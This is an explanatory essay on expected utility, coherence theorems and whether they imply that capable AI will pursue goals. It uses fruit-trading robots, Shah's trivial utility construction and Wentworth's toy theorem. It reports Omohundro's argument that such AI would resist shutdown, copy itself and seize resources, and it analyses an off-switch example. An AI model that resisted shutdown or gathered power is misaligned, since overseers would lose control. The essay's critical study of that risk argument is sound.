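# Why any behavior maximizes some utility function, and what AI risk arguments need beyond that

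## What are utility functions and coherence theorems, and how did they enter the case for AI risk?

Economists and decision theorists often model a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility. The agent attaches a number to every outcome, weighs each number by the probability of that outcome, and takes the action with the highest weighted total. From about 2007, several researchers worried about artificial intelligence (AI) safety used this model to predict how very capable machines would behave. They argued that such machines would act like expected utility maximizers whatever their design, and that a maximizer with almost any goal would try to stay in operation and gather resources. Critics answer that every possible behavior maximizes some utility function, so calling a machine a maximizer predicts nothing about it. The dispute depends on what a utility function is and what the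 theorems about utility establish.

### The terms, with a robot that trades fruit

A hypothetical robot stands at a market stall with one fruit (an apple, a banana or a cherry) and ten cents, and traders come by with offers.

A *world state* is a snapshot of the universe at a single instant, as AI researcher Richard Ngo described it on his blog Thinking Complete (2019). For example, the robot has an apple in hand and ten cents in its purse. A *history* is the full sequence of what the robot has observed and done, either up to some point or over a whole run, in which case writers also call it a trajectory. Different histories can lead to the same world state. If one robot stands idle all morning with its apple, while another swaps its apple for a banana and then swaps back at no charge, the two robots are in the same state at noon but have different histories.

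A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, including histories that never occur. "Accept any swap that brings an apple and refuse the rest" and "accept every third offer, whatever it is" are both policies.

*Preferences* compare outcomes. Roughly, the robot prefers an apple to a banana if it would take the apple when offered both. Many choices have uncertain results, so decision theorists extend preferences to *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a wheel at the stall that yields an apple with probability 0.7 and a cherry with probability 0.3. A guaranteed banana is also a lottery, with probability 1 on one outcome.

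A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Suppose the robot's utilities are 10 for an apple, 6 for a banana and 0 for a cherry. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The wheel's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than the banana's 6, so a robot that maximizes expected utility gives up its banana for a spin. If the wheel yields apples only half the time, its expected utility drops to 5 and the robot keeps the banana.

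The same calculation works for whole policies. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey in which Lionel Levine invites other mathematicians into the field, describes an agent with a model of how the world works. That model and a policy π together fix a probability Q(τ) for every complete trajectory τ, and the agent picks the policy with the highest sum of Q(τ) × u(τ) over all trajectories. Levine's utility function u assigns numbers to entire trajectories. An economist could instead assign them only to final world states, and then the idle robot and the robot that swapped back and forth would score the same. The kind of thing a utility function assigns numbers to is its *domain*, and the choice of domain matters a good deal in the dispute over AI.

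### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The classic reason to expect an agent's choices to fit this pattern is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in the 1940s. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions, or axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley words all four carefully in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Here are rough versions that use fruit as an example.

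*Completeness* requires that the robot can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if the robot likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as a cherry, then it likes an apple at least as much as a cherry. *Independence* requires that if the robot prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip between an apple and a cherry to a coin flip between a banana and a cherry. The shared chance of a cherry makes no difference. *Continuity* requires that if the robot ranks apple above banana above cherry, then it prefers some wheel that almost always yields an apple, with a small risk of a cherry, to a sure banana, and prefers a sure banana to some wheel that almost always yields a cherry. A robot that would take the sure banana over any risk of a cherry, however tiny, breaks this axiom.

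According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To construct one for the three fruits, let an apple have utility 1 and a cherry utility 0. The axioms imply that there is exactly one probability p at which the robot is indifferent between a sure banana and a wheel that yields an apple with probability p and a cherry otherwise. Let p be the utility of a banana. Now take any lottery with probabilities a for apple, b for banana and c for cherry. By independence, replacing the banana with its equivalent wheel doesn't change how the robot ranks the lottery. The result is a lottery between apple and cherry alone, with probability a + bp of an apple. The robot prefers whichever lottery gives the better chance of an apple, and a + bp is the original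 lottery's expected utility, a × 1 + b × p + c × 0.

For the robot at the stall, p is 0.6. Its utilities of 10, 6 and 0 are equivalent to 1, 0.6 and 0, or to 100, 80 and 50, because multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any of its choices. Apart from such rescaling, the utility function is unique.

The theorem establishes that there are numbers that reproduce the agent's choices, but it doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent prefers. Three fruits allow six strict rankings, and under each ranking the middle fruit can take any value between those of the other two. A robot with any of these preferences satisfies the axioms. The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome either, so outcomes can be fruit in hand, final world states or complete trajectories. It also doesn't show that the agent has any such numbers in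 its head, since an agent can satisfy the axioms by following rules of thumb and never multiply anything by a probability.

### The money pump

The theorem doesn't refer to loss or harm either, as Thornley points out. A robot that violates the axioms just has no utility function of this kind. The usual argument that this is a problem for the robot is a *money pump*.

Suppose a second robot prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple. Suppose too that the robot will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and ten cents. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and a cent, and the robot accepts. The trader then offers a banana for the cherry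 and a cent, and the robot accepts again. Last, the trader offers the original apple for the banana and a cent. The robot accepts, and now has the apple it started with and only seven cents. The trader can repeat these trades until the robot has no money left.

Philosophers call a strategy *dominated* if another available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Refusing all three trades would have left the robot with the same apple and three more cents, so making them was a dominated strategy. The argument assumes that the robot cares about its cents. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives its agent a reason to care about money, because the agent prefers any fruit to nothing and can buy fruit with money.

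Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, collected a family of such arguments in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the explainer site Arbital. The essay illustrates the money pump with pizza toppings, then moves on to subtler failures. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 1 orange and only 5 apples. No single trade was absurd, but no fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges makes sense of all three. Another failure concerns beliefs. Someone who gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7 will trade one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because the weighted sum is 1.04. They lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands, which is why the weights have to sum to one.

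Yudkowsky draws a money pump against violations of independence from an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin flip in front, where one side of the coin means no prize, so the two preferences together break the independence axiom. To exploit them, someone could show a person a switch that selects the gamble, set to the $1 million option, and say that the coin will land in a minute. Before the flip, the person is choosing between the 50% and 45% chances, and pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin comes up in their favor, they now face a choice between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pay another penny to move the switch back. Compared with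 leaving the switch alone, they lose two pennies if they win the coin flip and one if they don't.

AI safety writers loosely call results of this kind *coherence theorems*. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the term for two sorts of result. Some link choices that fit no consistent ranking to dominated strategies. Others, such as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, map an agent whose decisions have certain properties onto a mathematical structure. Yudkowsky describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says no mathematician would accept them as proofs.

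### From maximizers to dangerous machines

According to Thornley, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro was the first to apply this reasoning to AI. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) conceded that an AI produced by a complicated process need not obey any particular list of axioms. He therefore based his argument on what he called vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. He claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximizer.

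Omohundro also argued that advanced AI would lose vulnerabilities that animals keep. A male bird once mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution corrects only failures that actually occur, so it would remove this habit only where shiny bumpers were common. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for failures that had not yet harmed it and fix them in advance. Omohundro argued this from first principles, with no such system to examine, and whether real systems could or would do it is an empirical question.

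The second half of Omohundro's argument assumes a system that maximizes expected utility. He described rational systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility," so whatever their goals, they benefit from using resources efficiently, surviving, acquiring more resources, and finding new ways to raise their utility. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, calls these subgoals drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." The published version (Omohundro 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. He wrote that without special precautions, it will resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

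*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is switched off. Omohundro added that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted at him.

Omohundro's early talks also put conditions on the conclusion. In 2007 he said the drives follow for an agent whose goals go better with more resources. He thought designers could try to counteract the drive to acquire by giving a system goals with built-in limits on resource use, though the pressure would remain. He said a chess machine would want to build a spaceship, because space is where the resources are, "especially if their time horizon is very long." In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he compared two ways of writing down the chess robot's goal. If the utility function rewards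 a high count in the robot's internal register of games won, the robot can raise the count directly without playing. If the function rewards wins that happen in the world, that shortcut is worthless. So even in these early talks, the content of the utility function made a large difference to the predicted behavior, with the robot's competence held fixed.

Yudkowsky's essay defends a weaker claim than this, about how an agent looks from outside: if we cannot catch it wasting things it wants, "we can view you as assigning coherent quantitative utilities to everything you want." His example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If Robert succeeds, an observer can fit a consistent price to his spending, perhaps $500,000 per life, even if he finds it repugnant to price a life and never thinks of such a figure. Yudkowsky grants that perfect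 coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that an AI much smarter than its observers would make its remaining mistakes where they could not see them, so to them it would look like an expected utility maximizer. He does not argue in the essay that such an AI would seek power, and he stresses that coherence leaves open what to value and by how much.

Thornley and Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, have each reconstructed the argument for AI risk that grew out of this work. Thornley covers the steps leading to expected utility maximization, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, covers the steps from there to risk. The combined argument runs as follows.

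1. An agent whose choices do not fit expected utility maximization is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems do not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI systems act as if they maximize the expected value of some utility function.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility competently pursues a goal, and for nearly any goal it does better if it survives and gathers resources.
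5. So sufficiently capable AI systems will resist shutdown and compete for resources, and where their goals differ from ours they endanger us.

Critics have attacked the first two steps; Thornley, for example, denies that any theorem establishes step 1. Even if both steps hold, the move from step 3 to step 4 needs support, because "some utility function" in step 3 covers far more than "nearly any goal" in step 4. The axioms allow any assignment of numbers to any kind of outcome, including whole trajectories. When Omohundro listed agents that would develop the drives, he named ones that seek money, peace or happiness, play chess or prove theorems. Each has a recognizable goal about how some part of the world turns out, and each would plausibly do better with more time and matter. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the case, likewise starts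 from a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. That robot has an evident reason to prevent its own shutdown, but steps 1 to 3 give no reason to think that a capable AI would have a similar utility function.

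## Why does every policy maximize some utility function?

The axioms allow so many utility functions that any behavior maximizes one of them. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a one-line method for taking any policy and constructing a utility function that it maximizes. He was responding to people who thought they could infer that an AI has goals just from knowing that it is intelligent. The method is slightly wrong as written but easy to fix.

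### The construction and its proof

Suppose a policy π picks one definite action after every history. Shah defines

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects U(h, a) at each step of a run, and its score is the total.

The same construction works for the robot from the money pump, which pays three cents to get its own apple back. Its policy accepts all three trades, and each acceptance scores 1, for a total of 3. If the robot refused a trade, it would score 0 for that step and could never make up the difference, because no step scores more than 1. U doesn't include money, so losing the three cents doesn't lower the robot's score.

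The general proof is the same. With T steps and at most 1 point per step, no policy can score more than T. The policy π earns 1 point at every step however the world responds, so it scores T with certainty, which is the highest possible expected score. A policy that has any chance of departing from π has an expected score below T, because it loses at least one point whenever it departs. For runs that never end, one can multiply the points at each step by a discount factor γ below 1, once for every step that has passed. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − γ), and π reaches it.

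The proof works for any policy π, whether it belongs to a chess champion or a broken toaster, and for any environment, however random.

AI Impacts gives a version for someone who has only watched an agent and doesn't know its policy. A utility function could rate the observed history above every other history. This fits what the agent did, but any other policy that would have acted the same way along that history also maximizes the function. It therefore contains less information than Shah's U, and none about what the agent would have done if the trader had offered a pear.

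Shah's U contains that information only because its builder must already know what π does after every history to fill in the values. U is a trivial utility function that restates the policy in different notation, so it can't predict any action its builder didn't already know. One commenter on the post called it the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

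### The earlier version

Shah didn't claim the idea was new. He pointed to the bottom of the sixth page of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposes training an AI system in two parts. A *reward model* learns from people's feedback what they want, and an agent learns to act in ways that earn reward from that model. The plan only makes sense if some reward function would produce the behavior that people want.

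Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend, without disabling its monitoring systems, breaking out of its containment and so on. Leike and colleagues argued that if H isn't empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies always produce histories in H. Their "trivial example" rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H.

Now let H be the set of histories in which the agent follows π, and the result is nearly Shah's U. An agent can always follow π, so it can guarantee that its history stays in this H. For some other choices of H, chance could push the history out of the set whatever the agent did.

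The two works use the device for opposite purposes. Leike and colleagues welcomed the fact that a suitable reward function always exists, and immediately listed the questions this leaves open: whether the reward model has the capacity to represent the function, whether it can learn the function from a reasonable amount of data, whether it generalizes correctly, and whether the trained agent ends up behaving closely enough to H. They also wanted a reward function separate from the policy because anyone who understands it knows what the agent is optimizing for. A trivial utility function lacks this benefit, because the only way to understand it is to go through the behavior one history at a time.

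### A policy that switches itself off

A co-author of the reward modeling paper pointed out in a comment under the post that Shah's version has a gap when a run can end early.

Suppose a robot with an off switch on its chest has a run of ten steps, and its policy π is to press the switch at step 1. A policy also covers histories that never occur, and under π the robot sorts fruit if it is somehow still running at step 2 or later. Pressing the switch earns 1 because π prescribes it. The robot is then off and takes no more actions, so its total is 1.

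Suppose the robot instead sorts fruit at step 1, which departs from π and earns 0. It is still running, so at each of the nine remaining steps it can do what π prescribes for a running robot, earning 9 in total. So π doesn't maximize the utility function that Shah's recipe builds from it.

Scoring the whole history fixes the recipe. A history gets 1 if every action in it is the one π would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

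| What the robot does | U added up over ten steps | Whole history scored 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the switch at step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorts fruit at all ten steps | 9 | 0 |

π maximizes this utility function because no history scores more than 1 and π always produces a history that scores 1, however long the run lasts.

The co-author's own repair keeps the reward at each step but ends it permanently once a policy departs from π. This also works, because a rival policy receives the same reward as π until it first departs. From that step on, the rival receives 0, while π receives at least the 1 for that step.

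Shah replied that he had assumed the run never ends early, in which case either construction works. The off switch also fits this assumption if "stay off" counts as an action, which π prescribes for a robot that is off. Pressing the switch then scores 10 and sorting fruit scores 9.

The flawed version shows how much depends on the choice of utility function. A machine built to maximize the added-up U would avoid its off switch, because every further step of operation is a chance to earn a point. Omohundro predicted that behavior for a chess machine. A machine built to maximize the whole-history score would press the switch, even though both utility functions came from the same policy.

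### Policies that flip coins

Shah's definition assumes that the policy takes one action after each history, but some policies randomize. Suppose a robot twitches left or right with equal probability after every history. The natural extension is to score a history 1 if it contains only actions that the policy might take. The robot then always scores 1, so its policy is optimal.

But a robot that always twitches left also scores 1, and so does one that twitches left nine times out of ten. Under a utility function over histories, a policy that randomizes can be optimal, but it can't be the only optimal policy. The expected utility of a coin flip between two actions is the average of their expected utilities, which is never higher than the larger of the two. If one action is better, always taking it beats the coin, and if they are equally good, every mixture ties. For a robot that picks at random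 among all available actions, the extended recipe gives every history a score of 1, so every possible policy is optimal.

We can get an exact fit by counting the random number as something the robot observes. Suppose the robot reads a number from a generator and twitches left if it is even. Once the history includes the number, the policy takes one definite action after each history, so the original recipe applies. U now assigns utility only to twitches that match the numbers.

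Something similar happens with a robot that strictly prefers tossing the coin to either sure twitch. No utility function over the outcomes "left" and "right" fits this preference, because the toss's expected utility is an average of the utilities of the two and can't be higher than both. One does fit if "left, because the coin came up heads" counts as a different outcome from "left". In each case, describing what happened in more detail makes it true that the robot maximizes utility.

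### Behavior without goals

Shah gave examples of agents that fit his construction but that few people would say have goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action that starts with the letter "A", and an agent whose action for each history was chosen at random in advance. (That last policy is fixed once the choices are made, so the coin-flip problem doesn't arise.) He defined goal-directed behavior only by intuition, and none of these agents fits that intuition.

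He also saw no particular way to exploit them. A trader might get the twitching robot's coins if a twitch knocked them over the counter, but losing money only counts against an agent that wants money, and the robot doesn't seem to want anything.

Some commenters suspected that the robot would be dangerous, because it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might try to gain control of resources to keep itself in repair. Shah agreed that a highly intelligent agent trying to maximize its own twitching would be a threat. But the robot is not such an agent, only motor controls wired to a random number generator. If it breaks, it stops, and the utility function that fits its behavior assigns the highest utility to breaking at that exact moment.

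The two cases differ in the same way as the two columns of the table. One agent's utility is the number of times it twitches over ten steps, and it will break down after the first step unless it spends that step on repairs. It gets 1 by twitching right away and 9 by repairing itself, so it has a reason to survive. A score for matching the robot's actual behavior gives no such reason.

Even a real planning system could twitch forever, given the right goal. Suppose it values a twitch now at 1, a twitch at the next step at 0.4, the one after at 0.16, and so on. All future twitches together are worth at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67, so skipping a twitch now always loses more than it could gain. If the system can twitch at every step, it never pauses for maintenance, even if it predicts that it is about to break.

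In response to the objection that the worry was about intelligent agents and none of these is intelligent, Shah argued that an agent could in principle know how the world will develop, and how to steer it to different outcomes, without acting on any of that knowledge. Looking inside it, we might find an excellent forecaster that has no influence on its actions. Anyone who says such an agent isn't intelligent has made goals part of the definition of intelligence, and the question becomes whether anyone needs to build that kind of intelligence.

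A better objection is that nobody would build a highly intelligent machine that just twitches. Shah fully agreed, but pointed out that this is a claim about people and what they build. It may well be true, but it is a different argument from one that uses a theorem to draw a conclusion about every possible intelligent machine.

### What the theorem requires when nothing is uncertain

Most of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries. Shah notes that if the world is deterministic and an observer sees only which history the agent brings about, the axioms require only that the agent's preferences over outcomes be transitive. The observer can meet this requirement for any policy by ranking the chosen history above all others.

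In a later comment he turned this into an argument about AI risk. If the theorem really showed that advanced AI is dangerous, the danger should remain in a deterministic universe that the AI could predict perfectly. In that universe the AI has no use for probabilities, and the theorem implies only that if the AI chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C. Nobody could conclude from this that the AI would take over the world, so the original argument must depend on something other than the theorem.

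The comparison is fair, because the usual stories about dangerous AI don't depend on the AI being uncertain. An AI that could foresee everything would be more alarming than one that had to guess. A defender could say that the axioms were only meant as one premise among several. Shah would accept that, since he objects to people who leave out the other premises.

He suggested thinking of the theorem as a method of compression. With 100 possible outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, and describing an arbitrary set of choices means listing the winner of each pair. If the choices are transitive, one ranked list of the 100 outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but the theorem shows that 100 numbers are still enough to describe the choices of an agent who obeys the axioms. The theorem also helps someone who already has beliefs and preferences act on them under uncertainty.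 But whether an AI is dangerous depends on which outcomes it ranks near the top, and the axioms allow any ranking.

### An older version of the problem

Philosophers encountered this difficulty before AI safety researchers did. Shah later read James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996), an article on how to interpret decision theory, and said it had basically all the technical content of his own post. Dreier starts from the premise that decision theory has many theorems but no agreed meaning for "utility" and "preference".

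In its three trades, the robot took each fruit once and gave each up once, so its choices run in a circle. But we could count an apple offered as the alternative to a cherry as a different outcome from an apple offered as the alternative to a banana, and likewise for the other fruit. The three choices would then involve six outcomes, each of which appears once, and they would maximize a utility function that assigns 1 to the three outcomes the robot took and 0 to the three it gave up. This is a small example of Shah's construction.

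Dreier calls this move fine individuation. He argues that it is always available, because any two choices happen at different times and against different alternatives, so nothing an agent does can prove that it met the same option twice. To show that the robot is inconsistent, an observer would need to know that it doesn't care about the difference between the two kinds of apple. No choice could reveal this, because if a trader offered one apple against the other, the alternative to each would be an apple, and neither would still be the outcome in question.

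Dreier also argues that the advice to maximize expected utility is no use to anyone, because someone who breaks the axioms has no utility function to maximize, and someone who obeys them already maximizes one. He thinks the substantive advice is to pay attention to the axioms.

His remedy for fine individuation is to ask the person making the choices. If she says that she wasn't distinguishing between the two apples, her choices really were circular. This remedy requires more than behavior to detect inconsistency, which matters for anyone who hoped to judge an AI by watching it. For a machine, the nearest equivalent to asking would be evidence about how it represents its options internally.

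The philosopher John Broome used the same problem against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. On the moderate form of this view, no single preference is irrational, but an inconsistent set of preferences is. Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can say that his preferences aren't circular, because staying at home instead of visiting Rome isn't cowardly, and so is a different option from staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

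That sounds reasonable, but if Maurice may draw any distinction he likes, the robot may too, and then consistency rules out nothing. Broome concluded that the distinctions need a limit, and proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defense may pass this test, since a person can reasonably care about cowardice, but the robot's fails because nothing about the two apples justifies a preference between them. However, the test makes some preferences irrational on their own, such as a preference between two apples that don't differ in any way that matters, and the Humean wanted to avoid judging single preferences this way.

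A Humean can reply that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. One can also reject the finer descriptions and accept that transitivity isn't a universal requirement. Maurice's preferences are then circular, but he may still be rational. A review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, considers another option, in which utility measures how good outcomes are instead of how much someone prefers them. On that view, two equally good apples have the same utility even if the agent insists they differ. Bermúdez objects that such a theory can't guide action, because nobody can use the ranking by goodness directly when deciding what to do.

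Broome's test seems the most useful of these for the dispute over AI, because it shows that the axioms don't specify which differences between outcomes count. Anyone who calls a machine incoherent has to decide that first. Later arguments about AI do so by restricting the domain of the utility function, for instance to world states.

### What follows, and what doesn't

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a critical response to Shah, reduces his argument to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. So a system can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed. The critic calls this argument technically sound, and objects only that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

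The same point applies to probable conclusions. Grace describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that some AI is like that, and you then learn that its behavior maximizes some utility function. This would be true whether or not the AI was goal-directed, so your estimate should stay at 30%. The construction also can't show that an AI is safe or will lack goals, because a policy of seizing every power station in the world has a trivial utility function too.

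Shah's argument also weakens the common claim that a powerful maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and wrongly gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. That function is slightly wrong, but maximizing it leads at worst to a stubbed toe. Shah thinks the claim is plausible for functions that get some high-level concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Those are a small and peculiar part of all possible utility functions, and he would rather say that a slightly wrong *goal* can be catastrophic.

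If an AI contained an explicit utility function and computed which actions maximize it, he would expect goal-directed behavior most of the time, because a function that someone can write down inside a machine has to be fairly simple. We have no such reason to expect goal-directed behavior if we know only that an outside observer could fit a utility function to what the AI does.

The post separates two reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals, and it argues against only the first, that intelligence by itself implies goals. The second is that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems, and Shah has since said he thinks they probably will. He also suggested that researchers could try to build AI that is neither goal-directed nor an explicit maximizer of reward. The construction shows that no coherence theorem rules out such a system. Whether it would be useful, and whether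 anyone would choose it over a system that pursues goals, depends on engineering and on the people paying for it.

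## When does a coherence theorem rule out any behavior?

Shah's construction works because U may depend on anything that distinguishes what the agent did from what it didn't do. If we restrict what U can depend on, some behavior no longer maximizes any permitted U.

### The fruit trader again

The robot paid three cents to end up with its own apple. Suppose its utility u(fruit, cents) depends only on what it holds when the market closes, and increases with cents for any given fruit. The robot finished with the apple and seven cents, but it could have finished with the apple and ten cents by refusing all three trades. Since u(apple, 10) is greater than u(apple, 7) for every such function, none of them makes the circular trades optimal.

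Ruling out circling requires two premises that are not among the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The first is that only final holdings count. If utility may depend on the trades themselves, Shah's construction makes circling optimal again. The second is that more money is better. If cents don't matter, circling is as good as refusing to trade, and a robot that likes to own exactly seven cents would rather circle.

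Even together, the premises exclude fairly little. A robot that spends all its money on a cherry maximizes a u of this kind that assigns cherries a very high value. So does a robot that stands still, if u assigns a high value to the fruit it already has. The premises rule out paying for something the robot could have had for free, but they don't determine what it should end up with.

### Wentworth's toy theorem

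In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proved a result that needs no money or trader. At each time step, the agent sees the whole state of the world and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. The agent's choice can depend only on the current state and the time, so it has no memory beyond what the state records. The agent's values depend only on the state at a final time T. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, which Wentworth sets aside as the trivial case.

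The theorem is that some policies are optimal *only* in the trivial case, and it identifies which ones.

Suppose our robot can swap its fruit for any other for free at every step, so the state is just the fruit in its hand. Consider the policy of never swapping. If the robot starts with an apple, it keeps the apple when it could have finished with a banana, so if the policy is optimal, an apple must be worth at least as much as a banana. If it starts with a banana, it keeps the banana when it could have finished with an apple, so the reverse must also hold. The same reasoning applies to the cherry, so the policy is optimal only if all three fruits have equal value.

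| What the robot does at every step | What the final values must satisfy | Optimal for any unequal values? |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps whatever it holds for an apple | Apple at least as high as the others | Yes |
| Keeps an apple or a banana, swaps a cherry for an apple | Apple = banana, cherry no higher | Yes |
| Never swaps | Apple = banana = cherry | No |
| Swaps apple for cherry, cherry for banana, banana for apple | Apple = banana = cherry | No |

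The general proof works backward from the end. Let V[S, T] be the value of final state S. For earlier times, let V[S, t] be the highest value of V[S′, t+1] among the states S′ that the agent can reach next from S. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Wentworth's earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, introduces a similar idea with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. Each number the program stores has to equal the sum of the two before it, much as each V[S, t] has to equal the highest V the agent can reach at t+1.

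Suppose that two states both lead to either A or B at time t, and that the policy picks A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires V[A, t] ≥ V[B, t] and the second requires V[A, t] ≤ V[B, t], so the two are equal. The final states that the policy reaches from A and B must then have the same value. If the equalities from all such inconsistencies connect every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. Otherwise, we can group the final states that must have equal values, rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over others, and use each group's rank as its value. The ranking can't be circular, because a circle would be another inconsistency and would have merged the groups.

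A robot that never swaps fruit can exist, and a rock behaves much the same way. The theorem only rules out describing that robot as steering toward some final states over others. It doesn't establish whether the robot is stupid or safe, and the policy in the table that passes most easily pursues only apples.

Wentworth concludes that coherence rules out some behavior in what he calls optimization at a distance, where an agent acts now to influence something far in the future. This depends on the reward being zero at intermediate steps. If we could choose those rewards freely, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding its next action enough to outweigh everything later. He compares this to physics, where some arrangement of charges can produce any electric field, but only certain fields are possible in a vacuum, away from the charges. In reply to a question, he said the result should extend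 to goals that include a few intermediate rewards, provided there are long stretches with none.

He also notes that the theorem assumes a setting without uncertainty. If the agent can't see the whole state, the proof fails because it no longer makes sense to assign a value to each earlier state. Real agents never see the whole state. Wentworth expects the main lesson to carry over to them, but the theorem doesn't show this.

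### Behavior in situations that never arise

Watching the motionless robot keep an apple once wouldn't reveal any inconsistency, because it might prefer apples. We can see the inconsistency only if we know that it would also have kept a banana. So applying the theorem requires knowing the agent's *counterfactual* behavior, meaning what it would do in situations that may never arise.

Wentworth had made this point to Shah before publishing the theorem. In a review of Shah's post, he called the statement that all behavior can be rationalized as expected utility maximization "wildly misleading." He argued that a coherence theorem starts from some notion of resources and outcomes and connects efficiency in those terms with maximizing expected utility. To fit every system into this scheme, we have to choose the outcomes in an uninteresting way, for example by counting entire histories as outcomes.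 He added that even this works less well once we specify a system's full counterfactual behavior, as we often can. He expected the theorems to yield real predictions about a bacterium swimming in search of food, including some that experiments could refute.

Shah agreed with much of this. He accepted that his statement was misleading in isolation, that maximization isn't an empty notion if we know an agent's counterfactual behavior, and that coherence theorems are informative if we assume that there is a limited resource, that the agent doesn't care how it uses the resource, and that it does care about other things the resource can affect. These assumptions are close to the two premises in the fruit example. He was also willing to change his title to deny a link to AI risk instead of a link to goal-directed behavior. But he asked how someone who knows only that a future AI is "intelligent"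 could know its counterfactual behavior. Wentworth called this a fair answer, and in the later post he exempted Shah from his complaint that the criticism usually reflects ignorance.

Shah may have conceded slightly too much. His construction covers counterfactual behavior, because U is defined after every history, whether or not it occurs. Knowing what an agent would do in other situations reveals an inconsistency only if the same outcome is available in more than one situation. A robot that starts with an apple and one that starts with a banana can both finish with a cherry. These are the same outcome if we count only the final fruit, but if we count the whole history they are different outcomes, and no inconsistency can arise. So the theorem can rule out behavior only if we both restrict the utility function's domain and know what the agent would do in other situations.

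In the discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a commenter illustrated this with two prize rooms, both of which can be reached from either of two doors. An agent that enters by the front door picks Room A, and one that enters by the side door picks Room B. If only the room matters, both choices can be optimal only if the rooms have equal value. Now suppose each state also records how the agent got there, and the agent gets a bonus of 3 for having walked straight ahead. "Room A from the front door" and "Room A from the side door" are then different states, and walking straight ahead from either door is optimal. When states contain their own history, paths never merge, so the theorem doesn't rule out any behavior.

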